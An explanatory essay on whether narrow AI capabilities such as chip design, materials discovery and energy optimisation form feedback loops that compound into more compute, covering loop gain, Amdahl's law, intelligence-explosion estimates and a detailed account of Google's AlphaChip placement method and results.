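# Narrow AI capabilities that compound into further capability: chip design, materials and energy

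## One-off advantages and advantages that feed their own growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on chips, the materials and factories needed to make them, and electricity. AI systems now help engineers design chips, search for new materials and cut the power that data centres use. Each of these is a narrow capability, meaning skill at one kind of task, whether or not the system can do anything else. Unlike most narrow capabilities, these produce something that AI developers need. A better chip gives its owner more compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems. More compute can produce a better AI system, which may then design a better chip. The value of a lead in such a field depends on whether this feedback loop occurs and, if it does, whether it speeds up or fades.

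Code-breaking gives a one-off advantage. Someone who secretly learns to break a widely used cipher can read other people's traffic until those people change the cipher. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. An attacker who found the same weaknesses could no longer read a target's new traffic once the target made the same move, but could still read old traffic already collected. Reading that traffic would not make the next cipher easier to break, whereas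 the chips that a chip-design tool helps produce can be used to build the next tool.

A one-off advantage helps its holder once and does not improve the means of making further gains. A compounding capability produces output that improves the inputs people use to build that capability or its successors. Either kind can be large or small. A tool that trims a chip's wiring by one per cent might go unnoticed even though it can compound, while breaking a cipher could matter enormously in a war. Code-breaking can also help a compounding capability, for example if it is used to steal a rival's chip designs. The theft would give a one-off gain to the thief's own chip programme, which is the part that compounds.

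### The four links of the chip loop

A chip-design tool compounds only if its product finds a way back to it. That path has four links:

1. The tool improves a chip design.
2. The design becomes working hardware.
3. The hardware becomes compute in someone's hands.
4. That compute improves the tool or its successor.

A loop exists only if all four conditions hold. A successor is any later system that does the same work, including a general-purpose model that replaces a specialist tool. The toolmaker, the factory and the buyer of the chips can be separate companies, as long as someone at the end of the chain uses compute for something that improves chip design.

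Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) call this the chip technology feedback loop in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They also describe a software loop, in which AI writes better AI software, and a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build more chip factories. The chip technology loop covers all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them), so a tool that does one design task well is a small part of it. On the fourth link, they argue that more compute makes AI more capable even if the software stays the same. It also lets the owner run more copies in parallel, which is much like having more researchers.

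A feedback loop can produce little further improvement if its loop gain is low. Loop gain is the further proportional improvement that one unit of improvement causes in the next round.

### From idea to installed chip

How strong the links are depends on how companies make chips. In *The EDA Primer*, Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) count thirteen stages between the first plan and volume production. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the supply of electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips. The main stages run roughly in this order, though they overlap and engineers often go back a step.

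| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the chip's main blocks, its memory and the connections between them | The chip designer, such as Nvidia or AMD |
| RTL (register-transfer level) | Engineers write code that describes what the circuits do at each tick of the clock | The chip designer, which also licenses ready-made blocks from firms such as Arm |
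| Verification | Engineers simulate the design, and prove parts of it correct, to find mistakes | The chip designer |
| Synthesis | Software turns the code into a list of logic gates and their connections | The chip designer or a partner, with EDA tools |
| Placement | Software and engineers give every block and gate a position | The same teams |
| Routing | Software draws the wires between them | The same teams |
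| Tape-out | The finished layout file goes to the factory | The chip designer or its partner |
| Fabrication | The factory makes masks, the stencils for each layer, and builds the circuits on silicon wafers | A contract manufacturer (foundry), such as TSMC |
| Packaging and testing | Technicians enclose the silicon, connect it to memory and look for faults | The foundry or specialist firms, with the designer's engineers |
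| Installation | Chips go onto boards, into racks and then into data centres | Server makers and data-centre operators |

A single chip can involve four companies. OpenAI (2026) said that it designed its first chip, Jalapeño, that Broadcom turned the design into silicon, and that Celestica handled the boards and racks. TSMC manufactures the chip on its 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

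Design takes most of the time needed to produce a new chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a new leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months, hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out alone. Fabrication then adds two to four months. Wong and colleagues give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to the first silicon, and three to four months for wafers to pass through the factory. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Correcting it can take months and require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced chip.

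Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many AI chips as already exist would take about twelve months, based on the yearly doubling of Nvidia's AI chip revenue. Added to the earlier figures, this suggests that going from a new design to that many chips takes at least two and a half years at the industry's usual pace, even if the 18 months already include fabrication, and can take a little over four. By comparison, training a new frontier model, the main delay in the software loop, takes about three months.

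Even an excellent tool may barely shorten the whole project if it helps with only one stage. Wong and colleagues say verification takes up to 70% of the effort. When it takes that much, a tool that eliminated all the other work would still leave 70% of the effort. AlphaChip, Google's system for positioning a chip's large blocks, works within only one of the other stages.

Some newer tools attempt the entire design. Krishna and colleagues, at the company Verkor, gave an AI agent (a program that carries out a long task by itself) a 219-word requirements document. Within twelve hours it had completed the layout of a small processor with a 1.48 GHz clock. By the team's comparison, the processor performs about as well as an Intel Celeron from mid-2011. The gain so far is in the speed and cost of design, and the chip is far behind the best current processors. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes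 a later version of the agent, which spent about 80 hours designing an accelerator for running AI models. A chip of that type could at least contribute to further AI development.

Verkor's small processor exists only as a layout file, so the second link is still missing. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts a mask set for a 2-nanometre chip at more than $30 million, and a factory charges the same for masks whether the layout took twelve hours or two years. Cheap design does help indirectly, because it would make some chips that sell in small numbers worth making.

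The fourth link, from extra compute to better chip design, may not hold. If a placement tool already trains overnight on a handful of machines, a thousand more might do almost nothing for it. The loop would then depend on some other system, probably a much larger one, that could use the extra compute to improve chip design.

### Games, trades and proteins

AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi, plays all three at a superhuman level. *AI as IA* (2025) gives it as an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence, which is vastly better than people in one area and unusable outside it. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so its games became the training data for its own next version. This meets the literal definition of a compounding capability, but the game records were useful only for playing, and Google had to supply all the compute.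 AlphaZero fails at the first link of the chip loop because no move in Go improves a chip. DeepMind's success at Go did inspire engineers to try the same style of learning on chip design, but they applied the method themselves, without using the program's output.

So it matters which input a capability improves, because compute can be used for any purpose, like money, while records of a game are useful only for that game.

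A trading system is the hardest case because it makes money. A program that trades well earns profits that can buy chips to train a better program. Something close to this happened in China. *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025) describes how Liang Wenfeng, whose fund High-Flyer uses AI to predict markets, began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 and started the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer's research budget paid for DeepSeek's work, and DeepSeek used the 10,000 Nvidia processors that the fund had collected, according to The Edge Singapore. The fund's average return in 2025 was 56.6%, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) treats this as adding to the money DeepSeek could draw on.

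Trading technically meets the definition of a compounding capability if the compute it funds goes back into trading models, but by that standard so does every profitable business, including a bakery whose owner spends the profits on processors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same effect across the whole industry, with investors putting more money into AI companies and into better and more plentiful hardware as AI improves. This effect matters for the pace of AI, but it isn't specific to trading. It seems better to keep the word "compounding" for capabilities whose output is itself an input to AI, or becomes one through engineering, and to count profits as funding.

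There are two practical reasons for this distinction. First, a trader's profits buy chips at the market price, and until factories expand, most of those chips would otherwise have gone to another buyer, whereas a better chip design gets more compute out of the same factory. Second, trading advantages fade, or at least come and go. Before its strong results in 2025, the hedge fund High-Flyer had apologised to investors, stopped taking new money and seen its assets shrink to about 60 billion yuan. The distinction is still a little blurred, since a trader rich enough to finance a new chip factory would add to the world's compute.

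A protein-structure predictor, which works out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is a simpler case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses protein folding as its example of high intelligence in a narrow domain. The results help biologists and drug designers. A reasonable standard for saying that an advantage compounds is that someone can name each link back to AI and measure its effect. A standard loose enough to count healthier chip engineers as a link would include every useful thing. By the stricter standard, the protein predictor is a one-off advantage for AI, even if the medicines that come from it are worth more than any chip. Materials discovery is closer to meeting that standard. Davidson and colleagues note that basic materials science does feed into semiconductor research, sometimes with very long delays.

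### Narrowness as a safety measure

Several proposals for safer AI would let systems exceed human ability only in particular fields. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, favours a series of domain-specific superintelligences because, he argues, they pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for building controllable tools instead of general superhuman AI. Its chapter *Engineering the future* places AlphaGo among the least problematic systems because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. The *Singapore Consensus* also lists limits on a system's autonomy, generality or domain intelligence as research directions for safety.

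These proposals rely, to differing degrees, on the assumption that an AI system confined to one field is dangerous only within that field. This holds for AlphaGo, but an AI system that only designs chips can affect other fields, because its chips are used to train systems of every kind. Energy, one of Suleyman's chosen fields, raises the same problem. He also names data centres as a driver of rising demand for electricity, so an AI system that made power cheap would remove a limit on AI.

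None of this refutes Suleyman's point that a system confined to one field may well be easier to contain. The worry is what other people and systems do with its output and, in the extreme case, whether its owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Aguirre's plan partly addresses this by keeping caps on compute alongside the narrow tools. If the cap held, it would break the last link in the chip loop, however good the designer became.

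Other proposals draw the boundary by what a capability's output is used for. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) allows application-specific AI research, including drug discovery and materials science, but restricts designing better AI chips and improving how they are fabricated. Research on a new chip material would presumably be allowed until someone tried to manufacture chips with it.

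*A Narrow Path*, a plan for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, includes a separate criterion against AIs improving other AIs. One commenter objected that the criterion covers few extra dangers and would prove either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. A reply defending the plan pointed out that the criterion covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and exempts code that people write. That reduces the burden on ordinary software, but it would not obviously exempt a chip-design tool that learned its skill in training. The objection is strongest if most such feedback loops are weak, because the criterion would then forbid useful tools in order to stop growth that would have died out anyway.

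## When a feedback loop grows and when it dies out

Suppose a better chip-design tool gives its owner 1% more compute, and that gain goes round the chip loop again and again. Call the loop gain k. If the first improvement is x, the next is kx, the one after that is k²x, and the total T is

T = x + kx + k²x + k³x + …

Multiplying every term by k gives the same series without its first term, x, so the total T satisfies kT = T − x, which gives T = x/(1 − k). This formula holds only when k is below 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink towards zero.

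With x = 1% and k = 0.1, the total comes to about 1.11%, barely more than the first gain. With k = 0.5, it comes to 2%. With k = 1, every round adds another 1% for as long as the loop lasts, which is steady exponential growth. When k is above 1, the growth rate rises with each round. At k = 1.2, the tenth improvement is more than 5%.

A capability can therefore compound and still produce little further gain. If k is 0.1, compounding makes the owner's initial advantage only slightly larger, and the owner has to find the next improvement by other means.

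### What k is made of

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another.

For a chip-design tool, k depends on how much extra compute improves the tool, how much a better tool increases compute, and what share of that increase the tool's owner captures. Take some invented values. Suppose 1% more compute makes the tool 0.3% better, and a tool that is 1% better yields 0.2% more compute. Half of that compute goes to the owner and half to rivals, who buy the same chips or copy the method. The owner's loop gain is then

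0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

and a 1% gain ends up as 1.03%.

For the world as a whole, the captured share is 1, because any compute the owner doesn't capture goes to someone else. If rivals use theirs equally well to improve chip design, the world's loop gain is 0.06. That is double the owner's gain, but it would have to be about 17 times higher to reach 1. If the world's gain were instead 1.2 and one company captured half the compute, that company's own loop would have a gain of 0.6 and die out, even as the industry as a whole accelerated.

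### How long each round takes

Loop gain is a per-round measure, so growth per year also depends on how long each round takes. A chip cycle that delivers a 10% gain every two years averages 4.9% a year. Software that improves by 1% a month gains 12.7% a year, or 27% over two years.

The delay per round matters even when two loops have the same k. With k = 0.5, four further rounds bring a 1% gain to 1.94%, close to its final 2%. That takes eight years if a round lasts two years. If a round lasts three months, roughly the time it takes to train a new frontier model, it takes one year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software partly because software rounds are much shorter than hardware rounds.

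A loop with k below 1 still dies out, however fast it runs, and a slower loop whose k stays above 1 eventually overtakes it.

### The part that stays slow

A tool that speeds up one part of a process leaves the rest at its old pace. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and engineers now apply Amdahl's law to any process with several parts. If a fraction p of the time goes to work that becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

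1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a chip project lasts 30 months, and a tool handles a stage that takes 3 of them. Making that stage ten times faster saves 2.7 months, so the project runs 1.10 times faster. Making it instant saves only another 0.3 months, which raises the factor to 1.11. If the tool instead sped up 90% of the project tenfold, the project would finish in 5.7 months, more than five times faster. Even if the tool did that 90% instantly, the remaining work would still take 3 months.

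The same effect lowers k as a loop runs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary computing processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each makes up half the cost, a 1% improvement in the one AI can improve cuts the total by about 0.5%. Once that process is ten times cheaper, it makes up only one-eleventh of the total, and another 1% improvement saves about 0.09%. They call the result a growth spurt, in which the loop accelerates for a while and then stalls on the part that AI cannot help with.

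Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. AlphaEvolve, Google's coding agent, has improved kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one heavy operation on an AI chip. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. That limits gains of this kind.

The slow part may shrink, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that all need doing, and the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. If that share fell from 50% to 10%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from twofold to tenfold. This seems a fair description of a general model that learns to do more of an engineer's job. It fits a placement tool badly, because the tool still only does placement when given more compute.

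### Forethought's three loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, apply similar reasoning to whole industries. The feedback loops they describe, in software, chip technology and chip production, each accelerate if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, because the next doubling then takes less time than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an imaginary AI researcher, which writes one paper a month on fixed hardware, to show when a feedback loop grows. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, because the easy ideas have gone. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers,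 the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, which is impossible in a real system. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows when it needs more than twice as many.

Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research behind it doubles. If AI does all the research, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research it does, r equals the loop gain k. A loop with r below 1 fades, but it can still be fast for a while. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a year.

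Davidson and colleagues give these estimates for each loop by itself, once AI has taken over all the work in it:

| Loop | Main delay | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance that it accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | About 50% | 12 to 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | About 5 historically, fewer for thinking alone | About 65% | 6 factors of ten |
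| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 1, or more if robots also improve robots | About 80% | 5 factors of ten with energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three.

The software estimate is based on how much research past gains in efficiency required. Central estimates by Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI trends, range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with 1.4 for image recognition. The figure for chip technology is how many times computing power per dollar has doubled for each doubling of hardware research. Chip production needs no new ideas, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough raw materials.

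No loop can keep k above 1 forever, because research cannot improve a technology beyond its physical limits. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) measures the remaining distance to those limits in effective compute, which treats halving the operations needed for a task as equivalent to doubling the hardware.

- **Software.** A person learns over a lifetime with roughly 10²⁴ operations of brain activity. Davidson and colleagues assumed that an AI system of about human level would take 10²⁹ operations to train, five factors of ten more. They add another 4 to 12 for better data and for algorithms better than the brain's, and take the midpoint, 13.
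- **Chip technology.** Landauer's limit is the least energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. It allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. At ten erasures per operation, an ideal chip could carry out 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ when they wrote. The current kind of chip could deliver only about a 200-fold gain, which is fewer than eight doublings.
- **Chip production.** AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

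Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note and the odds in the table very rough. The odds leave out regulation and conflict. They apply only after full automation, and no tool for a single design stage is close to that.

Even the software loop does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its strength using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that using Claude sped up their work about fourfold. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, so the speed-up was about 9% per point, compounded, and k was about 9/15, or 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the average gain per point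 lower, but they also believe that the gain per point has been increasing. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that newer systems were probably approaching the threshold.

Loops that raise the same quantity add together, so a weak chip loop can matter more alongside another loop than alone. The world's chip loop in the earlier illustration, at 0.06, turns a 1% gain into 1.06%. A software loop at 0.6 turns it into 2.5%, and the two together turn it into about 2.9%. If the software loop were at 0.95, adding the chip loop would push the sum just past 1, although the chip loop's contribution would arrive years later.

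*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this and also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity, meaning infinite growth within the model, in under six years.

### What Moore's law cost

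Chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades, so the industry's history is a test of the chip loop. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared that pace with the research behind it. They added up research spending at dozens of chipmakers and equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while they assumed transistor density grew steadily at about 35% a year. Output per researcher therefore fell by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. Other ways of counting the industry's spending put the rise in researchers between 8-fold and 26-fold.

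This means the industry's own loop gain was below 1 for the whole period. Engineers were already running better design software on better computers. If that loop had sustained itself, a constant number of researchers could have kept up the pace, but it took 18 times as many.

Even so, k need not stay low. Among the fields that Bloom and colleagues could compare and in which they found ideas getting harder to find, semiconductors had the mildest diminishing returns. Each 1% increase in transistor density made further progress about 0.2% harder, while the corresponding figure for the US economy as a whole was 3.4%. This means each doubling of research effort supported about five doublings of density.

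So k for chip technology is roughly five times the percentage by which 1% better chips increase research effort. That percentage has to be 0.2 for k to reach 1. If AI did all the research and its work grew in line with compute, the percentage would be 1 and k would be about 5. Most tools are far below this. If a tool accounts for 4% of the industry's research effort, making it 1% better adds 0.04% to that effort and eventually about 0.2% to density. That matches the 0.2 in the earlier illustration, and 4% is probably a generous estimate for a tool that handles one stage of design.

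### Factories and experiments

The research spending that Bloom and colleagues counted covered equipment and materials as well as people. A sceptic can object that factories and experiments, not ideas, limit the speed of progress, so a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting to use the same machines.

Davidson and colleagues accept that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. When ASML improves its lithography machines, for example, someone must build them and install them in a factory before they can print chips. But they argue that the slowest parts need not hold back the whole loop. Factories can often start printing a new chip design without delay. They think basic materials science, one of the slowest parts, contributes less to progress than chip design and ASML's research. They also expect AI to automate the quick parts first and then help shorten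 the slow ones.

The reply is stronger for chip design than for manufacturing. Existing factories can start making a better design right away, but most of the historical increase in transistor density came from making transistors smaller, which requires new machines. The high return of five doublings therefore comes largely from manufacturing, where the objection is strongest. A tool that improves only chip layout may get a much lower return.

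A shortage of compute can also slow software progress, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Forethought answers that more efficient software lets the same hardware run more experiments. Small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Better training methods could shorten training runs. Forethought still lowers its best guess for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2 when hardware stays fixed, a range in which progress could either fade or accelerate.

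The data have not settled whether software progress can accelerate without more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace compute with research labour. In its main model the two substitute well for each other, and software progress could accelerate without more chips. When the model accounts for the growing size of the experiments that frontier research needs, however, extra labour achieves little without a matching increase in compute. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way, since researchers can already extrapolate from very small ones. If experiments do have to grow, software cannot accelerate far on a fixed stock of chips, and the slower chip feedback loops would limit the pace of software progress too.

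## AlphaChip: how it lays out a chip and what Google reported

Google built AlphaChip for macro placement, which means deciding where a chip's large components, such as its memories, go on the surface. When Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they predicted that AI would shorten chip design time and that better chips would in turn speed up AI. They published a fuller account in *Nature* the next year, and Google named the method AlphaChip in 2024.

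Placement is hard to automate because there are many layouts to choose from and each one takes a long time to check. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, calculated that 1,000 groups of components can be placed on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, whereas Go has about 10³⁶⁰ possible states. Commercial EDA tools can take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout, but a learning system needs tens of thousands of attempts. AlphaChip therefore simplifies the circuit and uses a quick estimate of each layout's quality.

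### How AlphaChip places a block

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core, and AlphaChip lays out one block at a time. A block in Google's main test had up to a few hundred macros (large components) and millions of standard cells (small logic gates).

1. Software describes the block as a graph, in which each node is a component and each edge is a connection.
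2. A partitioning program groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and treats each cluster as one node.
3. The software divides the block's surface into a grid. The limit is 128 rows and 128 columns, but the experiments used about 30 of each on average.
4. A neural network, the agent, places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. It gives every grid cell a probability, skips cells that would become too full, and picks one of the rest according to those probabilities.
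5. Once all the macros are in place, a force-directed method positions the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.
6. The software scores the finished layout and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely. The next attempt begins with an empty grid.

This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The agent receives nothing until the layout is complete. The reward is then the negative of the proxy cost, the quick estimate of layout quality:

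R = −(W + 0.01 C + 0.01 D)

W stands for wirelength, C for congestion and D for density. To estimate the wire that one connection needs, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the components it joins and takes half the perimeter. On the grid, this is

(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

so a connection between components at (2, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 8) has a length of 4 + 6 = 10. W is a scaled total over all connections. For congestion, the software draws simple trial routes and averages the most crowded 10% of grid cells. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

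Congestion affects the cost substantially despite its weight of 0.01, because W is scaled to a small number. On one block in the 2020 experiments, which used a reward without the density term, W was 0.047 and C was 0.87, so congestion contributed 0.0087, roughly a sixth of the cost.

The formula leaves out power and timing, which are what chip designers care about. Mirhoseini and colleagues used wirelength partly because it is quick to calculate and tends to correlate with both.

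### Practice on earlier chips

AlphaChip can use what it learned from previous chips, whereas older placement programs start from scratch on each one. An "edge-based" graph network makes this possible by turning the circuit into numbers the agent can use. Each node represents a component and starts with a list of numbers for features such as its type and size. The network recalculates every edge from the two nodes it joins, then recalculates every node as the average of its edges. After several rounds, each node's numbers also reflect components several connections away.

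The team first trained this network to predict the wirelength and congestion of 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five blocks from Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). They then made the network part of the agent and pre-trained the agent by having it place 20 TPU blocks over 48 hours. For each new block, they fine-tuned the agent for up to six hours on that block alone.

On Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the result a pre-trained agent reached in six, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). A pre-trained agent could also place a new block in under a second without fine-tuning, though fine-tuning gave better results. Results also improved as the team pre-trained the agent on more blocks, going from 2 to 5 to 20.

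Every new TPU gives AlphaChip more blocks to practise on, so it can keep improving from one generation to the next, although the extra practice takes more compute. This experience helps only with the task that produced it, as with AlphaZero's record of its own games.

### The results in *Nature*

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the pre-trained agent on five TPU blocks it had not seen. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those from RePlAce, a leading academic program that models components as electric charges repelling one another. A commercial EDA tool then placed the standard cells around each set of macros and measured the result. The table's timing figure is how late the slowest signal arrives, in trillionths of a second. Lower is better for every measure in the table.

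| Block | Layout | Wire (metres) | Power (watts) | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers | 51.12 | 3.74 | 136 |
| 1 | AlphaChip | 51.29 | 3.59 | 84 |
| 1 | RePlAce | 52.14 | 3.70 | 374 |
| 2 | Engineers | 62.92 | 3.56 | 75 |
| 2 | AlphaChip | 59.11 | 3.13 | 59 |
| 2 | RePlAce | 61.07 | 3.52 | 97 |
| 3 | Engineers | 20.74 | 1.42 | 18 |
| 3 | AlphaChip | 20.80 | 1.38 | 11 |
| 3 | RePlAce | 18.84 | 1.36 | 193 |
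| 4 | Engineers | 29.16 | 2.17 | 58 |
| 4 | AlphaChip | 28.50 | 2.21 | 52 |
| 4 | RePlAce | 27.37 | 2.21 | 58 |
| 5 | Engineers | 37.99 | 3.23 | 107 |
| 5 | AlphaChip | 36.59 | 3.28 | 68 |
| 5 | RePlAce | 31.83 | 3.24 | 156 |

AlphaChip's layouts had a smaller worst delay than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks, but a larger total delay on three of them. Across the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.8% less wire and 3.8% less power. Most of the saving came from block 2, where AlphaChip's layout also needed 16% less area. Without that block, the savings were 1.3% for wire and 0.9% for power.

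RePlAce ran in under an hour on one processor. Mirhoseini and colleagues ran it without its option for optimising timing. They judged its layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable because signals arrived too late or the wiring was too congested. On blocks 4 and 5, which passed, RePlAce used less wire than AlphaChip and no more power. The team also tried simulated annealing, a classical search method that makes random changes and accepts worse ones less often over time. The best of its 80 runs on each block averaged 14.4% more estimated wire than AlphaChip and 24.1% more congestion. Other researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats established methods.

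The paper's best-known claim is that AlphaChip produces a layout in under six hours, while engineers take months. The six hours cover fine-tuning on one block but not the 48 hours of pre-training, which Google can spread over many blocks. The human figure is less certain. The 2020 version of the work gave several weeks, and a caption in the *Nature* paper gives the same figure for one block, though even that is much longer than six hours.

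### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Google started using the method before the *Nature* paper came out. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e (taped out in August 2020), 15 in the v5p (September 2021) and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU (October 2022). Google also adopted 7 layouts for Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor, in March 2024.

AlphaChip's advantage over Google's engineers also seems to have grown. AlphaChip cut wirelength by 3.2% in the v5e blocks and by 6.2% in the Trillium blocks. Google released these figures alongside a 2024 addendum to the *Nature* paper, and The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported them. More practice may explain the increase, but the two chips contain different blocks, and some blocks leave more room for improvement than others.

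Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020, in which Google's engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It also came first more often than the human designers. Licence terms prevent Google from naming the tools or publishing the full comparison, so outsiders cannot check it.

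MediaTek has extended AlphaChip for its own products, including its Dimensity phone chips. Phone chips do little for AI training, so this use contributes little to the chip loop. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* reported that MediaTek has since become a design partner for Google's eighth-generation TPUs. That partnership could lead MediaTek to use its version of AlphaChip on AI chips. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology* reported that AlphaChip handled a limited set of blocks at both Google and MediaTek, and that people still did most of the layout work.

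Marini (2025), in *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*, says that AlphaChip also produced layouts for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, but does not say how many blocks it laid out.

### How much compute a better layout adds

Shorter wires take less energy to charge and carry signals with less delay. A better layout could therefore lower a chip's power use, allow a faster clock or make the chip smaller. Smaller chips let a factory fit more on each wafer.

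A lower power bill leads most directly to more compute, because electricity limits how many chips a data centre can run. Suppose AlphaChip's blocks use half of Trillium's power and wiring accounts for half of the power in those blocks. Both shares are invented. If wiring power falls in line with wirelength, 6.2% less wire saves

0.062 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.55%

of the chip's power, so the same electricity could run about 1.6% more chips. If an entire chip instead saved the 3.8% measured across the five blocks in *Nature*, the gain would be 3.9%.

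Even these small figures are uncertain, because less wire does not always mean less power. On blocks 1 and 3 of the five *Nature* blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used slightly more wire than the engineers' but less power, while on blocks 4 and 5 they used less wire and more power. The team took these measurements before detailed routing, and engineers finishing the chip might remove some of the differences or add new ones.

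A faster clock is less likely, because the slowest path anywhere on the chip limits the clock, and improving one block helps only if that block contains the slowest path. The *Nature* paper also treats timing as a requirement and does not count extra speed as a gain. A layout that starts closer to the requirement mainly saves engineers from fixing timing later.

For comparison, Trillium was 67% more energy-efficient than the previous generation and had nearly five times its peak performance, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaChip Has Secretly Transformed Microchip Design with AI*. Ironwood then doubled Trillium's performance per watt, according to insideHPC's *Google Launches ‘Ironwood’ 7th Gen TPU* (2025). A saving of 1.6% would account for about a thirtieth of Trillium's proportional gain in efficiency, so almost all of that gain must have come from other changes.

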